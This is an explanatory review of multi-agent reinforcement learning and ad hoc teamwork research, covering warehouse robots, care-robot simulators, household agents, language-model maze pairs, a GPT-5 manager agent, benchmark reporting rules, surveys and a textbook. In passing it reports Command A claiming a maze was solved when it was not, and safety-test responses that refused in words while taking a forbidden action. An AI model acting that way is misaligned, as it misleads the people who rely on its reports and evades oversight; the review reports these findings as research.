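Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, all at Edinburgh, proposed a remedy for no-conflict games, in which all agents prefer the same outcomes. Each agent trains as if the others will do whatever suits it best:

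$$\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi_i}G_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^{+}),\qquad \pi_{-i}^{+}\in\arg\max_{\pi_{-i}}G_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Here $G_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other agents' policies. In the climbing game, agent 1 now judges each row by its highest number, so A is worth 11, B 7 and C 6. Agent 2 judges the columns the same way and gets 11, 7 and 5. Both choose A, whatever policy the other started with. In larger tasks, a central critic estimates the value of every joint action during training, and each agent then acts on its own observations after training.

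The researchers compared Pareto Actor-Critic with seven other algorithms. It was the only one that found a best equilibrium in all three of the larger matrix games tested, including a three-agent version of climbing. In a two-agent foraging task with a penalty of 0.6 for every failed attempt to load, only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it achieved returns clearly above zero. When two agents had to push a boulder together, Pareto Actor-Critic lost points for the first half of training because its agents kept trying the joint push, but it ended with the highest return.

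The critic has to compare all joint actions, so the method suits only small teams. The variant replaces this search with individual and pairwise terms, like those in GPL, and can handle nine agents. It failed in the three-agent climbing game, where the best payoff depends on all three agents. Christianos and colleagues also point out that large teams may hardly ever find the right joint action by chance, so they would rarely get the high return that an optimistic method relies on. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration* (2026), by Ruoning Zhang and seven co-authors including Albrecht, addresses this problem. According to the group's *Publications* page, its method makes agents try potentially high-return actions more often during training.

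Optimism about other agents is a mistake when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, an agent that assumes its partner will do whatever helps it most expects 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If both agents assume this, both defect and get 1 each.

Optimism is also a mistake with an unfamiliar partner, even one with the same goal. In the climbing game, a partner from a team that settled on B will keep playing B, and if the agent insists on A, they both lose 30 points every round. Two optimistic agents can also fail together if they were trained separately. In the penalty game, the benchmark's other matrix game, the agents earn 10 if one plays A and the other plays C, but may lose 100 if both play A or both play C. One team may learn to have agent 1 play A and agent 2 play C, while another learns the reverse. If the teams swap their agent 2s, both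 agents in one new pair will play A and both in the other will play C, so each pair can lose 100 points every round.

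## Tests in simulated warehouses, homes and teams of language models

The Edinburgh benchmark simplifies warehouse work to a few robots that move one square at a time. Other studies have come closer to the real work of warehouses, carers and offices, but their warehouses, patients and office workers were all simulated, and none of the studies reports a deployment.

### Picking orders with Dematic

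Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, studied order picking, which means collecting the items that customers have ordered. All eleven researchers were affiliated with Dematic, which builds warehouse systems, and five were also at Edinburgh. The team measured success by the pick rate, the number of order lines completed per hour. An order line is one kind of item and the quantity required.

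In the first of the two arrangements they studied, people pick the items from the shelves and vehicles carry them. A picker and a vehicle have to reach the same shelf at about the same time, or one of them waits. A worker also learns slowly if it has to learn about every item location, and in the "Large" layout 24 workers move among 1,276 locations.

The researchers therefore split each decision between three levels:

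1. A manager network sees where every worker is, where each is heading and what the current orders contain. It assigns each free worker a zone, such as an aisle.
2. The worker's own network chooses an item location within that zone.
3. An ordinary route-finding program works out the shortest path and moves the worker along it.

The Large layout has 22 zones, so a worker chooses among about 58 locations at a time. The manager's reward is the sum of the workers' rewards while they carry out its assignments, and the manager and workers learn together. The researchers also blocked clearly useless choices. A vehicle can go only to shelves that hold something in its order, and a picker can go only where a vehicle is heading. These restrictions make learning easier but also prevent a picker from going ahead to wait for a vehicle.

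For comparison, the researchers used two rules that Dematic already applies. Under "Follow Me", several vehicles follow each picker along a short route through all their orders. The picker is never idle but may walk further than necessary. Under "Pick, Don't Move", each picker stays in one zone and the vehicles come to it. Pickers walk less, but a picker in a quiet zone has little to do.

The table gives the layouts and the average pick rates over the last 50 training episodes. The "Disjoint" layout is two warehouses joined by a passage, as when a company stores frozen goods separately. SEAC is the experience-sharing method of Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht.

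| | Small | Medium | Large | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles | 2 | 10 | 22 | 12 + 12 |
| Item locations | 200 | 400 | 1,276 | 1,392 |
| Pickers | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Vehicles | 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Pick rate: Follow Me | 901 | 1,098 | 1,230 | 568 |
| Pick rate: Pick, Don't Move | 784 | 982 | 1,124 | 677 |
| Pick rate: independent learners | 1,053 | 1,206 | 1,264 | 733 |
| Pick rate: SEAC | 1,020 | 1,185 | 1,263 | 740 |
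| Pick rate: SEAC with a manager | 1,028 | 1,242 | 1,371 | 804 |

SEAC with a manager beat the better of the two rules by 11% to 19% in every layout. Neither rule was best everywhere, which supports the researchers' argument that fitting such rules to each site takes companies a lot of engineering work. The manager made almost no difference in the Small layout, but it raised SEAC's pick rate by about 9% in the two largest.

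In the second arrangement, robots lift containers onto vehicles, which take them to a person at a picking station. The researchers tested it in an open-source extension of the benchmark's warehouse that does not simulate the person. In the larger of two layouts, independent learners achieved 86.0 picks an hour with a manager, compared with 80.4 without one. A rule that sends the nearest vehicle achieved 67.1. The researchers wrote this rule themselves, so beating it is weaker evidence than beating the rules Dematic uses. Without a manager, workers that shared one network achieved only 72.1, because identical workers kept blocking one another. With a manager that sent them to different zones, they reached 85.0.

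The "human" pickers in the first arrangement were also neural networks. They trained alongside the vehicles for 10,000 episodes, saw every order and every worker's destination, and always went where their policy sent them. In a real warehouse, the program would have to tell people where to go, and its advantage would depend on whether they followed its instructions, even when they preferred a different route. The study is good evidence that joint training can cope with warehouses of realistic size, but it does not test ad hoc teamwork, because every agent kept the partners it had trained with. Krnjaic and colleagues say future versions should take employee welfare into account.

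### Robots that care for unfamiliar patients

A care robot cannot train with every patient beforehand. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which a robot arm has to help patients it has not trained with. Six of the nine researchers were at Edinburgh, two were at the Honda Research Institute in Germany, and Albrecht gave his affiliation as DeepFlow. The group's *Publications* page lists the work under the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference.

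The robot has five tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm in bed and lifting a weak arm. To scratch an itch, it has to press on the right spot with a force of about 3 newtons while moving at 0.1 metres a second. The patient can help by holding out an arm or turning its head, but it may have a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement.

Patients differ in the ranges of force and speed they prefer, how much they dislike repeated poking, and how much each of these matters to them. A robot that stays within a preferred range earns the full reward for that preference, and outside the range the reward falls along a bell curve. If a patient prefers 0.06 to 0.14 metres a second, a robot moving at 0.18 earns about 14% of the speed reward. In the scratching task, preferences account for up to half of the maximum total reward.

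The researchers trained 630 patients for each task, each with its own robot, and then discarded the robots. In the hardest test, a new robot trained with only the five patients who cared most about speed and was then tested with the other 625. It earned significantly less reward with them than with the patients it had trained with. Almost all the loss came from the preference rewards, so the robot could still do the tasks but often not in the way the new patients wanted. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more patients, or when the researchers chose the training patients at random.

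This coordination gap differs from the one that methods such as LIAM try to close. The robot received the patient's preferences as a list of numbers, so it did not have to work them out, but it failed to act properly on preferences unlike those in its training. With a real patient, it would have to work out the preferences as well. The robot's network also had no memory, so it could not learn about a patient during an episode. The researchers offer this robot as a simple baseline for others to beat, and they did not test a learner with a model of its partner.

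The patients may also vary less than their number suggests. They differ in preferences, disabilities and any habits each developed with its own robot, but the researchers did not use BRDiv or a similar method to produce patients that require different responses, which they suggest as future work. Some differences arose by chance. When the researchers swapped partners among 32 pairs in the scratching task, one pair worked well only with each other.

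The simulator's main advantage is speed. A training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym, the older simulator that inspired it. To achieve this speed, the researchers left out cloth and soft skin, so washing an arm means touching 52 points on a rigid shape. The robot also receives exact distances and joint angles that a real one would have to estimate. Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks do not capture the full complexity of human behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that a robot trained in Assistax can help a person.

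### Written knowledge and small learned models

In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) doubt that large amounts of simulated experience are the right starting point for household robots. They argue that methods based mainly on data need many examples, produce models that people cannot inspect, and are hard to correct when something changes. Both researchers were in Edinburgh's School of Informatics, but the work did not come from Albrecht's group.

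Their agent combines three sources of knowledge:

- A logic program contains facts and rules about the home. One rule states that an agent cannot take something out of a closed fridge. Others are defaults that the agent can withdraw, such as the rule that books are usually in the library.
- Small decision trees predict whether a teammate is about to take a particular action. Each tree checks a few clues, such as what the teammate is holding and what it did in the last two steps, and stops as soon as one of them settles the matter. The first trees learned from only 1,000 examples, and the agent revises them when its predictions fail.
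- GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, guesses which household task will come next. A separate program removes or reorders guesses that do not fit the home or its past routines.

The agent then plans for the current task and the next one together. If it has to fetch a board game for guests, for example, it can pick up the wine on the way. A home with one agent and one person has about 10²⁵ possible states, so the agent plans first by room and then by place within a room, such as the kitchen table.

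The researchers tested the agent on 100 daily routines in VirtualHome, a simulated house. The table compares weaker versions of the agent with the full version, which averaged 26.8 steps and 361 seconds. A value of 1.4 means that the team needed 40% more steps or time than with the full agent.

| Version | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without predictions of the human's actions | 1.1 | 1.1 |
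| Without guesses about the next task | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Without either | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Language model chooses every action | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Predicting the teammate's actions kept the agent from duplicating the teammate's work. In one routine, an agent without predictions kept going for the same objects as the human, and the team took 34 steps, compared with 28 when the agent made predictions. But guessing the next task helped more than modelling the teammate did. The language model did worst when it controlled every action, even though the researchers corrected up to three of its mistakes in each trial. In a separate test, the program that checks its guesses improved results more than careful prompting did. Teams with two such agents needed about 20% fewer steps than a team with one, and teams with three needed about 30% fewer.

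These results show that the parts work well together, but not whether the combination is better than end-to-end learning, in which one network learns everything from experience. The only purely data-driven comparison was with the language model choosing actions from a prompt, and the researchers did not test a learner like LIAM or GPL. The "human" was a logic program with preferences that the agent did not know at first. Its regular behaviour may suit an agent that also reasons by rules.

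A designer can correct the rule about the fridge without retraining anything, whereas a trained network has no separate rule to correct. It would be hard to write rules for wiping a moving arm with the right force, but a robot in Assistax learns this by practice. Dodampegama and Sridharan maintain that writing down the knowledge takes much less effort than training a system purely on data, but their experiments did not measure this. The two approaches overlap in practice, since the warehouse study relied on hand-written zones, restrictions and route finding, and the household agent relied on learned trees and a language model.

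### Language models that solve a maze alone but not in pairs

Language models have broad general knowledge and can talk to their partners. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a study from EPFL in Lausanne and Microsoft Research, tested whether models that can solve a task alone can also solve it together. The researchers describe the study as a test of whether language models have picked up ad hoc teamwork without specific training for it.

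The task is to find a path through a maze on a 6 × 6 grid, usually seven to nine steps long. Each of two agents receives a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents exchange up to 50 messages and have to agree on every move. Nobody tells them how to describe a square or who should lead. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracts the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checks it against the maze. If the shortest path has length $a$ and the agents end at distance $b$ from the goal, they score

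$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

On a path of eight steps, a pair that stops two steps short scores 0.75.

The study tested 32 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. These four date from 2025, so the scores are an outdated measure of the models in use in late 2026. Each model tried 100 mazes with the full map, 100 with both half-maps, and 100 with a copy of itself as a partner.

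With the full map, about half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps by themselves, and almost all did worse still when working with a copy of themselves. This last result is convincing because a single model with both half-maps had the same information as the pair. Performance dropped the most for small models that companies had trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5 nano.

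One failure began when two copies of Grok 3 wrote coordinates in different orders. One put the row first and the other the column, so (1,2) was an open path to one and a wall to the other. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither copy detected the mismatch. Jointly trained teams with different private conventions have a similar problem, but these agents could have resolved it with one sentence. The most successful models did so at once. In a typical opening message, o3 defined its coordinates, stated where the start was and asked for the missing squares.

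Pairs of different models are closer to ad hoc teamwork, and their scores depended on which model spoke first. o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation but 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to adopt its partner's vaguer way of describing the maze. A pair seldom did better than two copies of its stronger member, even though the stronger model could refuse any bad move. Grok 3 mini, which questioned wrong moves instead of accepting them, was one of the best partners.

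The researchers used this finding to help weaker models. When o3 wrote only the first message and a weak model took over, the pair's score rose substantially. Bringing in o3 after two weak models had exchanged several messages helped much less. The first message must have helped mostly by giving the pair a shared way to talk about the grid, since o3 had seen only half of the maze and could not have included the solution.

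Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a separate ability that current training neglects. The maze results support this for the models they tested, but a maze is a narrow task in which both agents share a goal and can communicate freely. Some of the gap may come from how models interpret the instructions. Cohere's Command A, for example, sometimes declared the maze solved when it was not. The researchers expect the gap to be wider in real work, such as two programs editing different parts of the same software, but they did not test this.

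### Learning about a partner from the record of play

A language model can adapt to a user by reading the conversation so far. The networks in the 2026 benchmark by Jing and colleagues were not language models and learned only from game records. They read a record of play to help them adapt to their partners, but they did not adapt.

The researchers tried three training methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a network on records in which another learner improves from beginner to expert, in the hope that the network will continue the pattern with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from a record of play. A version of a third method, AMAGO, learns from the same records but tries directly to maximise return. These are the average returns with partners that follow hand-written rules:

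| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Scores varied widely between partners, which the averages don't show. The four families of partners ranged from ones that could do little without help to ones that could cook alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the first two methods scored 0 with the two least capable families, about 10 to 12 with the third and 40 with the most capable. An agent acting at random came within about five points of each of these scores, so the partners apparently earned nearly all the points by themselves.

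In another kitchen, the learners hurt performance. With the least capable partners, they averaged −18 and −23, while the random agent scored 0. Wrong deliveries lose points, so the learners were probably serving the wrong dishes. Larger networks performed modestly better but still did not improve during play.

The scores do not show whether the learners misjudged their partners or never learned to cook well enough. A useful next test would be to give the network the exact rule its partner follows and check whether its score rises. If it does not, better partner modelling would not help.

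### A language model as manager

An agent that assigns work in an office faces a problem much like the warehouse manager's, but the tasks are vaguer and no simulator can test every option. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposed assigning such work as a challenge for AI research. All seven researchers, including Albrecht, worked at DeepFlow.

Their "Manager Agent" receives a goal from a client, breaks it into tasks that depend on one another, and assigns these to people and AI agents. It then checks progress and changes the plan when necessary. The paper treats this partly as ad hoc teamwork, because workers may join or leave and the manager has not worked with them before. If the manager has a good idea of how its workers may behave, the paper returns to Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's approach, in which each worker follows one of a set of possible policies.

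The researchers built a simulator, MA-Gym, with 20 workflows such as a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a university's application for accreditation. Programs played the human workers and the client. Three managers, all using GPT-5, ran each workflow five times and could take up to 100 actions per run:

- The random manager had to use a type of action drawn at random, and GPT-5 filled in the details.
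- The step-by-step manager reasoned about the situation before each action and could use any type.
- The assign-all manager gave every task to the worker who seemed most suitable at the start, and then did nothing more.

| Manager | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assign-all | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that stopped managing after the first step achieved the most goals. It was also much faster than the step-by-step manager in 16 of the 20 workflows. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks had to wait for human workers. But it was better at respecting constraints such as legal requirements, especially in workflows with many documents and checks. No manager did well on goals, constraints and time together.

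The researchers suggest that a manager's interventions can sometimes do harm. The scores are consistent with this, but the limit of 100 actions may also have lowered the scores of a manager that used them one at a time. The random manager finished in 2.7 hours on average but completed none of the tasks in its plans, so speed alone says little about how well a manager performed.

These scores are also weak evidence of how well a language model can judge unfamiliar workers. The assign-all manager matched tasks to written descriptions of the workers' skills, and an accurate, complete description removes much of the uncertainty that makes ad hoc teamwork hard. The main scores do not separate good judgement of workers from good planning.

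GPT-5 broke tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often as the slightly older GPT-4.1 and created 26 times as many links between tasks, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and requested progress updates. GPT-5 also achieved more goals, but it still neglected the client and breached constraints despite its greater planning ability. Both models date from 2025, and such a large difference between them suggests that results for newer models could be quite different.

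### How the rules for reporting change the scores

Comparisons between such agents depend on how researchers score their runs. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined this in *Rollout Cards*, using the audit of 50 programs described earlier. Masters was at DeepFlow, and Liu and Albrecht were at Nanyang Technological University. In the paper, a rollout is the complete record of one run, and a reporting rule is the procedure that turns a set of rollouts into a score.

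To measure the effect of the rule alone, they took outputs that other researchers had already published and scored them again in different ways:

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | The scoring program | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | How the program finds the answer in the text | 1.0 point |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Whether a missing answer counts as a failure | The gap between two systems falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
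| τ-bench, customer service with software tools | Whether the final database or the list of actions must be correct | 16.9 points, and the order of two models reverses |
| MLE-Bench, data science contests | Whether success means beating the median or winning gold | The success rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |

Both systems in the software test used GPT-4o, but one failed to submit a repair for 50 of 500 problems and the other for 4. Ignoring missing answers therefore makes the first system look better than it is.

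The change on MLE-Bench is the largest but the least surprising, because winning gold is harder than beating the median. The τ-bench result is more worrying because the two scoring methods rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders, although both are reasonable attempts to measure the same thing. The researchers argue that the problem grows as tasks become longer, because there are more decisions about what to count. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, but the two with the simplest tasks showed the smallest changes.

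As a remedy, they propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with every score. It contains the record of the runs, the rule used to calculate the score and a list of what the rule leaves out. Other people can then investigate new questions without repeating the experiment. In published records from one set of software-writing teams, failed runs used a median of 78,523 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and successful runs 11,586. More communication did not guarantee success, although difficult tasks may have caused both the long conversations and the failures. In records from a safety test, about a fifth of the responses whose wording counted as safe came with a forbidden action, usually alongside a written refusal.

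Researchers who publish a rollout card can still choose a flattering rule, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge, but readers can see which rule they chose. The choice also matters in the maze experiments, where a pair that stops two squares short on an eight-step path scores 0.75 if partial progress counts and 0 if only a complete route does. Davidson and colleagues report both measures. They also had two other models repeat some of GPT-4.1's grading, and the average scores barely changed.

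## Surveys and the textbook

Readers of a survey can learn which methods researchers have tried and which assumptions those methods share. A survey can't establish which method works best, because the original experiments used different tasks, partners and scores and were not repeated for the survey. Work that the survey left out may also fill some of the gaps it appears to show.

In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) recorded eight assumptions for each method, such as whether the other agent's behaviour can change. Their survey, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2018, comes from Stone's laboratory in Texas, though Albrecht gave Edinburgh as his affiliation. The survey has 29 entries for methods that learn another agent's policy from its actions. Only three of these allow the behaviour to change, and eight work when the learner sees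 only part of what is happening. The counts are approximate because many of the original papers were vague about their assumptions, and Albrecht and Stone had to infer them.

### Seven ways to model another agent

Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about another agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style of play. They sort modelling methods into seven classes.

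Policy reconstruction builds a model of another agent's policy from its observed actions. The oldest example is fictitious play, from 1951, which counts how often the other player has chosen each action. These counts don't capture how the player reacts to events, so later methods keep separate counts for different recent histories. The number of histories grows quickly. If a model distinguishes the last five observations and each can take ten values, it needs up to 100,000 sets of counts. A poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm starts with a model in which the opponent plays a Nash equilibrium, then adjusts it towards the opponent's observed play.

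Type-based reasoning methods, such as HBA, are faster than learning a policy from scratch if the list of types contains the right type or a similar one. Barrett and colleagues studied a pursuit game in which such an agent did well even when its list contained only types similar to its partners' true types.

Classification assigns a label to the other agent. Weber and Mateas labelled each recorded StarCraft game by expert players with one of six strategies, then trained programs to recognise the strategy from when a player first built each kind of unit. Training such a classifier takes a lot of data, and the resulting model is usually hard to update during a game.

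Plan recognition infers an agent's goal from its actions. In a method by Ramírez and Geffner, a goal becomes less likely the more inefficient the observed actions would be for reaching it. If a foraging agent starts midway between two items, each five steps away, and takes two steps left, it is still on a shortest path to the left item. Reaching the right one would now take nine steps in total instead of five, so the left item is the better guess. Most plan recognition methods assume that the other agent doesn't know it is being watched, which is rarely true of a teammate.

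With recursive reasoning, a learner simulates the other agent's reasoning, including its reasoning about the learner. The recursion must stop at some depth, usually with an agent that acts at random. In the climbing game, agents that reason this way deeply enough settle on B, as most of the learning algorithms did. They miss the best outcome even though they reason correctly about each other. Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to a large collection of games played by people and found that players reason to an average depth of about 1.5 levels.

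Graphical models represent the other agent's decision as a network of chance events, choices and payoffs. If no link leads from an item's level to the partner's choice of destination, the model predicts that the partner ignores the level when choosing. These networks grow too quickly to be practical for long tasks.

Group modelling makes one prediction for a whole team, which helps if the team's members coordinate their actions. Bowling and McCracken studied a robot footballer that joins an established team with a book of set plays. The robot knows the book but not the current play or its own role, so it scores each play by how well the play matches what its teammates are doing.

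The survey also covers ways to use a model that may be wrong, such as planning for the worst case among all models close to the favoured one. In the earlier foraging example, a learner that believes its partner will come with probability 0.8 values the level-3 item at 2.4 and prefers it to a certain payoff of 2. If the learner allows for an error of 0.1 in that probability, the value falls to 2.1 and its choice stays the same. If it allows for 0.2, the value falls to 1.8 and it takes the safe item. That choice would have protected it from the partner that really comes with probability 0.6, but would lower its expected payoff with a true helper.

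### Progress on the survey's open problems

Albrecht and Stone ended with nine open problems. The table compares them with later work.

| Open problem | Later work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Combining kinds of model | Dodampegama and Sridharan's household agent uses rules, decision trees and a language model | One representation that supports every kind |
| Learning policies from partial observations | LIAM models others from the learner's own observations | A method that needs no data from the others in training |
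| Exploring a partner's behaviour safely and cheaply | Edinburgh's login scheme learned to choose revealing actions | A way to limit the harm that probing does to cooperation |
| Finding what a partner's decisions depend on | Neural encoders pick out useful clues by themselves | A readable account of those clues |
| Saving computation | GPL adds up individual and pairwise terms instead of searching all joint actions | The same saving in tasks that depend on larger groups |
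| Behaviour that changes | Ravula and colleagues detect switches between known types | Models of partners that learn in unfamiliar ways |
| Actions that take time | Workers in the Dematic simulation choose destinations many steps away | Predictions of how long an unfamiliar partner will take |
| Agents that join and leave | GPL and CIAO handle teams of changing size | Tests with teammates that also learn |
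| Noticing and repairing a wrong model | Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's statistical test, which is older than the survey, can reject a model | An explanation of what is wrong and how to fix it |

The clearest progress has been on agents that join and leave, since almost every method in the survey assumed a fixed group. The last problem has seen the least progress. Albrecht and Stone suggested that correctness may be too strict a standard for a model, and that an agent should instead check whether its model is good enough to complete the task. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's bisimulation test can check this, but only if the partner's true type is already known.

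### The 2022 survey of ad hoc teamwork

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) covered the narrower problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates. Four of its eight authors were at Edinburgh, and the others included Stone in Texas and Sridharan, then in Birmingham. The team counted 464 papers on Google Scholar that used the phrase "ad hoc teamwork" but knew of no earlier comprehensive survey.

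They define the problem by three assumptions. First, the learner cannot agree on roles or train with its teammates beforehand, though it may know something about them. Second, it can influence what its teammates do but cannot change their policies or how they learn. Third, all the agents share an objective. Teammates may also have their own aims, as long as these don't conflict with the shared task. For example, a footballer may earn a bonus for each goal.

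The third assumption makes the problem narrower than the one HBA was designed for, since Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA in games where the players' interests conflict. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards, whereas Hu and colleagues had stressed the differences between the two.

The survey divides the learner's work into four subtasks. HBA and GPL deal with them in these ways:

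| Subtask | HBA | GPL |
|---|---|---|
| Representing knowledge | A list of types, usually written by a person | Vectors and networks learned in training |
| Modelling teammates | A probability for each type | A vector for each teammate and a prediction of its actions |
| Choosing actions | Planning over possible futures | Comparing the expected joint value of each action |
| Adapting to changes | Updating the probabilities after every action | Updating the vectors, and adding or deleting them as agents come and go |

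PLASTIC-Policy, by Barrett and colleagues, stores experience with past teams and a policy for each. With a new team, it finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and compares what happened next in each. The closer the match, the more likely the new team is to behave like the old one. According to Mirsky and colleagues, stored policies handle very large tasks better than planning does, but planning with a separate type for each agent is better suited to new combinations of teammates.

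They listed several open problems, and the field has made uneven progress on them:

- *Teammates that adapt.* They named HBA as a notable exception among methods not designed for such teammates. This is still a weak point. The partners in the 2026 benchmark by Jing and colleagues never changed their policies. In the maze study by Davidson and colleagues, both language models could adapt during the conversation, but most pairs did worse than one model working alone.
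- *Open teams with a limited view.* Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues tackled this combination in 2023, with fixed teammate policies.
- *Unfamiliar teammates.* In early 2022, the Edinburgh method for generating varied partners had results only from a 5 × 5 grid. BRDiv, L-BRDiv and ROTATE have since extended this line of work to foraging or cooking tasks.
- *How much variety is enough.* The survey called for a proper definition of the set of partners a learner should be able to work with. Minimum coverage sets provide one, but nobody can compute them for large tasks.
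- *Realistic tests.* Assistax and VirtualHome are more detailed than grid worlds, but the patients and residents in those experiments were programs.
- *Systematic comparison.* Many studies had not compared their method with others designed for the same version of the problem. ROTATE's tests included several rivals but left out L-BRDiv, so this criticism still partly applies.

Neither survey covers agents built on language models. Davidson and colleagues cite the 2022 survey and present their maze benchmark as an extension of ad hoc teamwork to such agents. The older definition of ad hoc teamwork only partly fits these agents. Two copies of one model have no prior agreement on how to do the task, but their shared training may make them behave in similar ways.

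### The textbook's two parts

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Foundations and Modern Approaches*, the MIT Press textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, mainly concerns teams whose designer trains every agent. It grew partly out of a tutorial that Albrecht and Stone gave in Melbourne in 2017. The first six chapters cover the introduction and foundations, and the rest cover deep learning and practice.

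| Chapter | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Applications, challenges and aims of the field |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | How a single agent learns, with a Mars rover as the example |
| 3. Games | Models of interaction |
| 4. Solution concepts | What counts as a good outcome |
| 5. First steps and challenges | Central and independent learning, changing partners, choice of equilibrium, credit and scale |
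| 6. Foundational algorithms | Joint-action learning, agent modelling, policy-based learning and regret |
| 7. Deep learning | Neural networks and how to train them |
| 8. Deep reinforcement learning | Value-based and actor-critic methods for one agent |
| 9. Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning | Central critics, value decomposition, agent modelling, shared networks and self-play |
| 10. Practice | Writing the programs and presenting results |
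| 11. Environments | The 78 two-player games, foraging, warehouses, Hanabi, Overcooked and others |

Albrecht and colleagues define a learning problem as a game model, which specifies what can happen, plus a solution concept, which specifies what the agents should achieve. The simplest model is a normal-form game, in which each agent acts once. Repeating it gives the agents a history to react to. A stochastic game adds states that change, and a partially observable stochastic game also limits what each agent sees. This model includes all the others as special cases, and with only one agent it becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem under partial observability.

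The models can make different assumptions about what agents know. Game theorists usually assume that every player knows the whole game. In MARL, an agent typically doesn't know the transition probabilities or even its own reward function, and has to learn from experience. HBA lies between the two, because an agent using it knows the task but not how the other players behave.

### Solution concepts and their limits

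The textbook covers more solution concepts than best responses and Nash equilibria. One of them, the correlated equilibrium, lets agents coordinate through shared advice. In the game of Chicken, two drivers heading for a collision can each stay on course or leave the road:

| | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stays | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Driver 1 leaves | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

In the Nash equilibrium that treats both drivers alike, each stays with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of about 4.67. Suppose instead that a device picks one of the three outcomes without a collision, each with equal probability, and tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to leave knows that the other is equally likely to stay or leave, so obeying is worth 4 on average and disobeying 3.5. A driver told to stay knows that the other will leave, so obeying is worth 7 and disobeying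 6. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each expects a payoff of 5.

An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome, so Albrecht and colleagues add further criteria. Welfare is the sum of the agents' returns, and fairness is their product. Returns of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3 all give a welfare of 6, but their fairness is 5, 8 and 9 respectively. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a crude measure. If one agent gets nothing, fairness is zero however much the others get.

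Another concept, regret, measures how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action every round against the same moves by the others. In the book's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. In a ten-round example, one player's total is −21. Defecting every round against the same opposing moves would have given −15, so the player's average regret is 0.6 a round.

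Albrecht and colleagues point out that this comparison treats the other player's moves as fixed. A tit-for-tat player would have answered constant defection with defection from the second round on, and the total would have been −27. An agent that minimises regret can therefore learn the wrong behaviour when its partner reacts to its moves. HBA's planning is meant to handle such partners.

### What the textbook leaves out

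Each half of the book has a section on agent modelling. The one in Chapter 6 covers fictitious play, learning with models of the other agents, and the value of information. The one in Chapter 9 covers neural models that predict other agents' actions and encoder-decoder networks that represent their policies.

The textbook has no chapter or section devoted to ad hoc teamwork. Albrecht and colleagues define MARL in a way that excludes training a single agent among others, so most of ad hoc teamwork falls outside the definition. They also treat teams whose members come and go as beyond the book's scope, though they cite the group's work on them.

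No chapter or section title mentions safety or language models either. In the preface, finished in February 2024, the authors say they also left out learned communication, evolutionary game theory, and an up-to-date list of algorithms. They chose to concentrate on ideas that would last. Their game models can represent a message as an action that other agents observe but that doesn't change the environment. However, the authors usually assume that agents start without knowing what any message means, which does not fit agents built on language models.

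### Availability and use

The PDF is free, but the licence does not allow commercial use or altered versions. The book's website also offers exercises, slides for chapters 1 to 9, and Python code written to be easy to read. Instructors can change the slides to suit their courses. The code is separate from EPyMARL, the group's research library.
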